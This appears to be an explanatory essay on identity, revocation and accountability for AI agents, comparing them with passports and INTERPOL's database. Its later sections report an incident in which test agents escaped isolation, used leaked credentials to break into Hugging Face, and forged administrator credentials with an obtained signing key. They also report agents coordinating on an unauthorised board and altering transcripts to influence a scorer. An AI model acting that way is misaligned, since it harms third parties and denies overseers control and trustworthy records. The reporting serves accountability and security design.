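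The statement names no algorithm, so it supports no conclusion about passports. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they are also restricting access to the research.

Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years to change their own systems and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. A company can replace the software on its servers, but states can't remotely update a billion passports. Agents are more like the companies' servers in this respect, because an operator can give all its agents new keys in an afternoon if the services they deal with already accept the new algorithm. An operator whose agents keep their keys in secure hardware may also have to wait for new hardware.

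### Short lives, lists and live checks

The issuer of an AI agent's credentials can also avoid much of the trouble that the passport system has with withdrawing them, by issuing credentials that expire within minutes and declining to renew any it wants to withdraw. Alternatively, it can publish a revocation list, as passport issuers do for signing keys, or answer live checks, which resemble searches of INTERPOL's database.

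| Method | When a withdrawn credential stops working | If the issuer goes offline | What the issuer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short life | When it expires | Agents stop as their credentials run out | When each agent renews |
| Revocation list | When the shop loads the next list | Shops go on using an ageing list | Nothing about particular visits |
| Live check | At the next request | Shops must refuse everyone or accept agents unchecked | Which agent is at which shop |

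Live checks show withdrawals soonest, but they are the worst for privacy and can put a heavy load on the issuer. If a million agents each make one request a minute and every shop checks every request, the issuer has to answer about 16,700 queries a second. By comparison, INTERPOL's database averaged about 126 searches a second in 2024.

The cost of short lives is constant renewal. If a million agents each renew every five minutes, the issuer has to process

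1,000,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 3,300 renewals a second.

| Lifetime of a credential | Renewals for a million agents | Longest use after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | About 3,300 a second | Five minutes |
| One hour | About 280 a second | One hour |
| One day | About 12 a second | One day |
| One year | About one every 32 seconds | One year |

Sharif's two proposals for agent certificates belong in the one-hour and one-year rows. A year-long certificate also needs a revocation list or a live check.

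Short lifetimes also make every agent depend on the issuer being available. If renewals are spread evenly and each agent renews just as its five-minute credential expires, an outage stops 200,000 agents in the first minute and all one million within five. If agents renewed halfway through instead, none would stop for the first two and a half minutes, but all would still stop within five, and the issuer would have twice as many renewals to process. When the service came back, a million agents would need credentials at once, and an issuer that could issue only 3,300 a second would take another five minutes to serve them.

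A passport system has no such single point of failure. If a passport office closes for a week, people who already have passports can still travel.

The best method depends on what the agent is doing. Short-lived credentials suit an agent that works all day through one platform, because it is already in constant contact with the platform. A shop about to send a large refund can wait half a second for a live check. For reading a product page, an hour-old revocation list is probably good enough. A service can also combine methods, for instance by using hour-long credentials and adding a live check before payments.

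None of these measures helps until somebody notices a problem. A thief who controls the machine on which an agent runs can renew its credential just as the agent would, and the issuer will keep approving the renewals. Short credential lifetimes work better against a thief who has copied a credential but can't renew it. The compromise of an agent can also go unnoticed, as in the 15 days when only the thief knew about Belgium's key, and a shorter credential lifetime doesn't shorten that period.

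Published tests cover little of this. Nguyen and Husain's simulated federation checks every request for an expired or revoked certificate. But they tested revocation only for a whole partner organisation, not for a single agent, and left out key replacement.

### When a revocation arrives but does not take effect

Issuing a revocation doesn't immediately stop an agent from acting. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) examines the period between an issuer's decision and the point at which the agent can no longer act. In the system studied, programs called gateways allow or block agents' requests to tools such as databases. To save time, each gateway stores a record of which agents have permission. A revocation must pass through six stages.

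1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. Its system queues a signed notice.
3. A receiving server acknowledges the notice.
4. That server verifies the notice and stores it.
5. Every gateway begins refusing the agent and confirms that it has done so.
6. Nothing the agent attempts takes effect during a stated period.

An issuer cannot safely call a revocation complete just because the receiving server has stored the notice. Liu and colleagues show this with two cases that are identical up to that point. In the first, all the gateways then refuse the agent. In the second, the link to one gateway is broken and that gateway goes on accepting the agent. Anyone who sees only the evidence up to storage must give the same answer in both cases, and "complete" would be wrong in the second.

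They then built the second case on 16 cloud machines. Two receiving servers each passed revocation notices to four gateways, and the researchers blocked the link between one server and its gateways. That server still acknowledged and stored every revocation. Out of 225 attempted actions in each round, its gateways let through 112, and all 112 changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a repeat on a fresh set of machines. When the link was working, the gateways let no actions through.

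The 112 actions, or 49.8%, reflect the design of the test, which cut off half the gateways, and do not measure how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment shows how much damage a broken link can do while the issuer's records look normal.

A further test used a live agent that chose its own actions. The researchers revoked its permission just after its first action in each task. When the revocation reached the gateways, all 31 of the agent's further attempts failed. When a broken link kept the revocation from reaching them, all 344 further attempts got through, and 145 of them changed something. The agent ran on an old, small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and completed its task in only 4 of 60 runs. The test is therefore better evidence about what stale permissions allow than about how a capable agent would behave.

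An agent can lose its permission in the middle of a job, which is a problem passports rarely have. Suppose Anna's agent is exchanging a television. It has arranged for a courier to collect the old one but has not yet ordered the replacement when Anna cancels its authority. The agent can no longer place the order, but the courier still comes. Liu and colleagues mention several ways to handle tasks already under way, such as pausing new actions until the gateways confirm the revocation, checking high-impact actions with the issuer, or ending the affected parts of the task. They don't recommend one for every case, since pausing everything can also do harm.

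Subagents make withdrawal harder. If Anna's agent has passed the work to another company's agent, the second agent may have its own key and a mandate that lasts until Wednesday. If a notice on Monday names only the first agent's credential, the second agent can keep acting for two more days unless the shop also checks where its mandate came from. Liu and colleagues cite proposals that would cancel all such delegated authority together. This works only if somebody has kept a record of who delegated what to whom, including across companies.

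Sending revocation notices by a second route helps when links are broken, but it adds message traffic. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways, Liu and colleagues compared an added repair route with a system in which gateways regularly fetch a log of revocations. When 20% of notices were blocked, the repair route cut improper actions per gateway from 50.5 to 0.9. When 50% were blocked, it kept the number to 1.7 but needed 9.5 messages per gateway, more than the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set beforehand.

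A revocation message can't reach a gateway that is completely cut off, but expiry still works there. If the gateway's stored permission for an agent lasts only five minutes, the gateway stops accepting that agent after five minutes without needing a message. It also stops accepting every honest agent whose permission it can't refresh. A designer has to decide whether it is worse to accept a revoked agent or to refuse an honest one. For payments, accepting the revoked agent is probably worse.

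Passports have the same gap between receipt and effect. When a state uploads a revocation list to the Public Key Directory, it learns that the upload succeeded but not whether the readers at a distant border post have loaded the list. An agent system can at least ask every gateway for confirmation. Liu and colleagues found this practical on a modest scale, though storing confirmations from 1,024 gateways one by one took 3.8 seconds. It is feasible inside one company or among partners, where somebody has a list of the gateways, but not on the open web, where nobody has a complete list of the shops that might accept a credential.

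### Who may revoke, and who can object

INTERPOL lets only the issuing country add a passport to its database. This rule stops one government from cancelling another's passports, but gives citizens little protection from their own government. According to Disclose's *Interpol*, an investigation based partly on internal documents, Turkey cancelled hundreds of thousands of passports on political grounds after a failed coup in 2016 and entered some of them in the database. INTERPOL deleted close to 74,000 Turkish documents between 2016 and 2021. Turkey registered another 560 in 2023, all of which INTERPOL considered problematic.

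The database was attractive partly because INTERPOL had tightened restrictions in 2018 on its better-known tool, the red notice, which asks police worldwide to find and arrest someone. Human rights lawyers writing for Just Security cited leaked Turkish intelligence documents as evidence that Turkey was getting around those restrictions by recording dissidents' passports as lost or stolen. They wrote that the aim was to have people deported to Turkey when they travelled. An entry in a list of lost passports looks routine, which may be why it attracted less scrutiny than a request for an arrest.

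The 74,000 documents are less than 0.1% of the database, so they don't make it useless for catching thieves. INTERPOL removed them, which shows that a central operator can examine entries and remove improper ones. But it did so only after Turkey had entered them, and a single entry is enough to get somebody stopped at a border.

People who want to challenge an entry face obstacles. INTERPOL refers those who ask about their passports to the Turkish authorities, according to *Turkey continues to misuse INTERPOL databases to target political dissidents* by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group critical of the Turkish government. This is little help to someone who has fled that government. An independent commission can order INTERPOL to delete data, and its statute gives it nine months to decide, but JD Supra's *Lyon, France* reports that 30% of deletion requests took longer in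 2024.

Reversals can also come in bulk. *Interpol cancels international alert on 24,511 Syrian passports* (Hadawe, September 2026) reported that INTERPOL had ended an alert it issued in 2024. Any rightful holder of one of those passports would have been under suspicion for at least 20 months.

For agents, more parties could have the power to revoke, and they have different reasons to use it.

| Who revokes | What they can withdraw | A good reason | A bad reason |
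|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | The agent's authority to act for them | They have changed their mind | To escape a purchase they regret |
| The operator | The agent's key | Someone has stolen it | To cut off a customer during a dispute |
| The issuer | The operator's certificate | The operator lied when enrolling | To keep out a competitor |
| The shop | Its own acceptance of the agent | The agent has abused the site | To make comparing prices harder |

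How far a revocation reaches depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents inside one organisation, agents in a federation with agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. A single organisation can stop all its own agents. Members of a federation cannot stop one another's agents on their own authority, so they need to agree in advance who may stop whose agents. The open internet has no central authority, and no issuer of agent credentials is trusted widely enough for every shop to respect its revocations.

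That lack of a central authority makes a dangerous agent harder to stop everywhere, but it also limits abuse. A shop that wrongly blocks an agent loses one customer, who can go elsewhere. A company that checks agents for a fifth of the web could shut an operator out of all those sites with one decision. If each person had only one root credential, as some proposals suggest, revoking it could cut that person off from every service that requires one. The Turkish case suggests that people with such powers will sometimes use them in ways the designers did not intend.

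Appeals do not have to slow down revocation, which must be fast enough to stop an agent that is emptying a bank account. The issuer could suspend the credential at once, give a reason and let someone else review the decision afterwards. The nine months that INTERPOL's commission allows would be far too long for a small business that sells through agents.

Appeals are harder with short-lived credentials than with passports. Somebody can find, dispute and delete an entry in INTERPOL's database, which is why it was possible to count the Turkish documents. When an issuer stops renewing an agent's credential, it adds nothing to any list. The operator may not be able to tell a deliberate refusal from a technical fault, and has nothing to appeal against unless the issuer has to record and explain the refusal.

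## From an authenticated agent to someone who answers for it

Revoking an agent's credential may stop the agent, but recovering lost money requires somebody to answer for what the agent has already done. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe an "accountability vacuum" in which people can commit fraud through agents and plausibly deny it. They propose giving each agent an identity that binds it to a responsible human.

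The argument that identity yields accountability has four premises.

1. Whoever deals with an agent can identify it.
2. Somebody records what the agent does.
3. The record leads to a person or organisation.
4. Some authority can hold that person or organisation to account.

| Premise | What supports it for a traveller | What supports it for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The passport and the traveller's face | A signed credential, if the agent presents one |
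| Record | The border authority's entry records | Logs kept by the operator, the shop and any companies in between |
| Responsible party | The traveller, whom the record names | A mandate or contract, if every company in the chain preserves it |
| Authority | Courts and police where the traveller is | Courts where the operator or customer has a presence or assets |

If a traveller breaks a shop window, the state that issued the passport can confirm who the traveller is, but it doesn't pay for the window. An agent's credential often comes from the company that runs the agent, and that company may have to pay for damage the agent causes. This liability helps the shop, but it also gives the company a reason to promise as little as possible.

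The first premise matters less than it seems to, because a shop that can show that Acme's agents took its money can sue Acme without knowing which of a thousand copies did it. The fourth premise matters more, because an operator may be abroad or may have closed down. Ramil and colleagues suggest tying collateral to an agent's actions in advance. That could help where no court can reach the operator, but somebody would still have to judge each claim, and a $100 deposit would not cover a $700 loss.

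### Acting for someone or as someone

In the OpenID Foundation's white paper, South calls it impersonation when an agent acts under its user's login. South instead recommends "on-behalf-of" access, in which the agent proves that it has the user's permission but remains distinguishable from the user. Ganesan explains that a token for this kind of access can name both the subject (Anna) and the actor (her agent).

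*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author, describes how Anna could grant that permission. It builds on OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people log in to one site with an account from another company, such as Google.

1. Anna logs in with that company, which issues a signed token with information about her.
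2. She registers her agent with the same company. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
3. She signs a third token, the delegation token. It refers to the first two, for instance by their hashes, and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission ends. It can also give an address where services can log the agent's actions.
4. The shop checks that the three tokens are valid and belong together before it lets the agent act.

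The references in step 3 prevent someone from attaching Anna's permission to a different agent. The content of the permission is harder to get right. Anna might write "buy a television for under $700, nothing extra", and an AI system would translate this into exact rules for her to approve. South and colleagues acknowledge that she may miss an error in the translation. If she did, her signature would be evidence that she agreed to rules she didn't intend.

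Agents that work for a team raise another problem. Suppose an agent in an office chat carries out one manager's request using another manager's access. A token with one subject and one actor cannot identify both managers and the agent, and according to South's white paper, no popular protocol supports shared agents.

### One purchase, two agents

Suppose Anna signs a mandate, valid until Friday, to buy one television for at most $700 with no extras. Her shopping agent finds a set for $640 and passes the purchase to another company's checkout agent. The checkout agent adds an $89 warranty, and the shop charges Anna $729.

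Who should bear the extra cost depends on where the limit was lost or ignored. If the checkout agent received the whole mandate and ordered the warranty anyway, the complaint goes first to its operator. The shop may share the blame if it also received the mandate and accepted an order outside it. If the shopping agent passed on only "buy this television with the usual options", the complaint goes to that agent's operator instead. If Anna approved a faulty translation that permitted warranties, she may have to pay.

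Sorting this out requires a record from every stage.

| Stage | What the record should contain | How attribution can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anna instructs her agent | Her signed mandate | The agent uses her login, so its actions look like hers |
| Her agent instructs the checkout agent | A second mandate, no wider than the first, that names both agents | The instruction is ordinary text that nobody signs or keeps |
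| The checkout agent orders | A signed order with the items, the price and both mandates | The signature covers the shop's domain but not the order |
| The shop stores the order | Everything it received | The shop keeps only the card number and a "verified" label |

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four stages preserves its record 90% of the time and that failures are independent. All four records would then survive in about 66% of purchases (0.9⁴). In the other 34%, at least one record would be missing, and a company could blame another without anyone being able to disprove it.

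Current standards handle a single delegation well, but Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no deployed standard let a service verify a chain of several delegations. They also cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, so many chains lose attribution at the first stage.

South and colleagues propose that the second agent state its permissions exactly before it acts, and that the user or the first agent approve and log the statement. If the checkout agent had replied "one television, up to $750, warranty permitted", somebody could have caught the mistake before the purchase. This works only if whoever approves the statement compares it with the original mandate.

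Even a complete record may not identify a party at fault. Anna's agent and her husband's agent could each stay within their mandates and buy a television for the same living room. Reid and colleagues warn of more serious failures that arise from interactions between agents and that no single organisation's controls can address.

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, already has a rule for some of these disputes. South and colleagues describe the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a principal can be bound by whatever a reasonable outsider would think the agent had permission to do. The shop might therefore hold Anna to the purchase even though the checkout agent exceeded its instructions. A mandate that the shop can read supports its claim to a $640 order, but makes it hard for the shop to argue that $729 looked authorised. It is uncertain how courts will apply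 this doctrine to AI agents.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, may also help Anna. If two parties agree on a security procedure and one of them skips it, the other may be able to escape the consequences of an error that the procedure would have caught. So if the shop agreed to check mandates and didn't, the loss could shift to the shop.

### Records that are hard to rewrite

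The companies that hold the logs of Anna's purchase all have an interest in what those logs contain. In Ganesan's design, the separate program that signs an agent's requests also writes a record of each action it allows or refuses. Each record lists the agent, the person whose mandate the agent acts under, the action, the target and the outcome. The agent never has the key that signs these records.

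Each record includes the hash of the one before. If record 12 is "order television, $640" and its hash is 5E2A, record 13 includes 5E2A. If somebody later changes $640 to $540, record 12's hash changes and no longer matches the one in record 13. A person with the signing key could repair the mismatch by rewriting record 13 and everything after it. To expose this, the program sends the latest hash with every signed request, so the shop has a hash from the original log that the rewritten log will not match.

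Ganesan calls the result tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, because an administrator can stop the program, but doing so leaves a provable gap in the log. The log covers only actions that pass through the program. Reports of other actions, such as edits to local files, come from the agent's own software and are labeled as such.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested all four premises. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using agents it meant to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI, the agents got around the isolation and found login credentials that others had left exposed online. They used some of these to break into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

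*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
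| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to unexpected behaviour by its models |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the incident |

Hugging Face had an excellent record of the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company analysed in hours with the help of AI. The company could tell that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but it didn't know which model they ran on and did not name an operator in its announcement. The incident therefore satisfied the second premise but not yet the third.

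The companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Attribution took a week from the end of the break-in and depended on OpenAI searching its own systems and sharing what it found, which a malicious operator would not have done.

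It was also hard to tell agents apart inside OpenAI. Many test runs shared one credential for an internal service, so no one could tell from the credential alone which agent had done what. On the message board, agents chose their own names, and one took a variation of another's name.

Some of the records were also false. METR found that agents had made small changes to parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, because they wrongly believed that the test's scorer would read them. METR's account has limits, because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the material, and let OpenAI redact non-public information. But the altered transcripts are a good reason to keep the signing of records away from the agent, as Ganesan proposes.

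That separation can also fail. OpenAI reports that agents obtained a signing key from the internal service and used it to make administrator credentials, which the service accepted. A leaked document signer key would cause the same kind of failure in a passport system, because the signatures would be valid but nobody with authority would have made them. A company can't reliably vouch for its agents with a key those agents can access.

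Identification did not always lead to action either. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity on its research systems to the agents' test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

### What a credential would have added

Even if these agents had carried signed credentials naming OpenAI, they would not have needed to show them, because they entered Hugging Face with other people's credentials. To change that, Hugging Face would have had to require an agent credential for all automated access, including the ordinary scripts its users run every day. OpenAI also had little reason to give these agents credentials for use on the internet, because it didn't intend them to reach it.

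A signature that the agents couldn't refuse might have helped more. If OpenAI's network had signed everything that left it, Hugging Face's log would have shown from the first day that the traffic came from OpenAI, saving about a week. But the agents got out by a route that bypassed OpenAI's controls, so the signing would have to happen somewhere they couldn't avoid. Separate credentials for each agent would also have helped OpenAI work out afterwards what each one did.

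Better protection for the users' own credentials would probably have helped more than either. If each credential had worked only with a key in its owner's hardware, the exposed credentials would have been useless by themselves. But the agents also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software, so they might have found another way in.

### California sues the operator

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, not a model or an agent. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. This claim depends only on the link to OpenAI, which the company has confirmed, and not on which of the 700 agents did what.

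Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state relies on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. The complaint says that OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. If a court counted each as one violation by both companies, the penalties would be

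80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, and orders to change how the company tests its models could cost far more.

OpenAI disputes the suit. A spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The court has not yet decided the case.

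Part of the dispute concerns access to records. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. The state also alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Other states also want answers, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. A legal duty to keep records of such incidents and hand them over would help these officials more than a name on every agent, which would not give them the missing records.

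### What the law asks of agents

Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents as of April 2026. Existing law can still apply to agents, and California is relying on statutes that were written without AI in mind. South and colleagues describe a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its own service.

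Laws that do mention AI mostly require telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent can satisfy that duty without naming its operator or customer. The duty may not apply when the agent deals only with a shop's software, since there is no person to inform. Otsuka and colleagues add that the Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate.

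Some US states have similar rules. Since 2019, California has banned passing off a bot as human to sell people something or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI with consumers to disclose it when a consumer clearly asks. There is no federal law on AI identity.

Japan's AI law of 2025 creates no binding obligations. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026, and China requires labels on AI-generated content. None of the rules described here requires operators to register each agent with a public authority. Operators that work across borders face conflicts, because an agent that meets the EU's transparency rules may still break China's labelling rules.

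### Should every agent have to identify itself?

A universal duty would go much further than these laws, and its first drawback would be a loss of privacy. In South and colleagues' scheme, the company that handles Anna's login takes part each time her agent signs in to a service, so it could learn that the agent visited a pharmacy, a recruitment site and a divorce lawyer in the same week.

The scheme could give Anna's agent a different pseudonym at each service, so that the pharmacy and the recruiter can't match their records by comparing identifiers. The login company could still match them. Verifiable credentials avoid this, because the agent can present signed facts directly to each service and choose which to reveal. A shop might learn the agent's $700 spending limit but not Anna's name. South and colleagues note that renewing and revoking these credentials at scale still needs work.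 The credentials also can't hide information that a transaction requires, such as the delivery address for a television.

People could use pseudonyms and still be held accountable if the intermediary that Chan and colleagues proposed kept their real names and disclosed them under a court order. This would keep Anna's name from curious shops while leaving a defrauded shop with a remedy. The arrangement works only as well as the courts that can order disclosure, and Turkey's misuse of passport cancellations shows the risk of letting a government decide alone. A court order also takes time, and Hugging Face needed to know within days who was attacking it.

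Small developers would find a universal duty harder to meet than large companies would. South's white paper argues that authentication could keep the open web from being locked down against agents, since sites could admit the agents they recognise. But Otsuka and colleagues see a risk of a two-tier web, and a student's open-source agent running on a laptop would probably be in the lower tier. Ramil and colleagues would use decentralised identifiers, which removes one barrier, but the student would still need an issuer that shops trust.

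The duty would also give more power to whoever issues the credentials. South and colleagues suggest that AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could act as identity providers for their own systems. That would be convenient for customers, who would not have to do anything new. But one company could then build an agent, vouch for it, keep its records and see where it goes. If a customer had a dispute with that company, the company would hold most of the evidence.

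People who intend harm can ignore the duty or use someone else's credentials, as the agents at Hugging Face did. This is a good argument for limiting the duty, like a duty to check signatures, to high-stakes acts such as large payments or changes to medical records.

It is hard to decide which acts are high-stakes. If identification starts at $1,000, an agent can split a $5,000 payment into ten of $500. To catch this, a service would have to add up each customer's payments, which a stable pseudonym allows without revealing a name. Other acts look harmless at first. The break-in at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset on a platform built for sharing datasets, so a rule that covered only obviously dangerous acts would have missed it.
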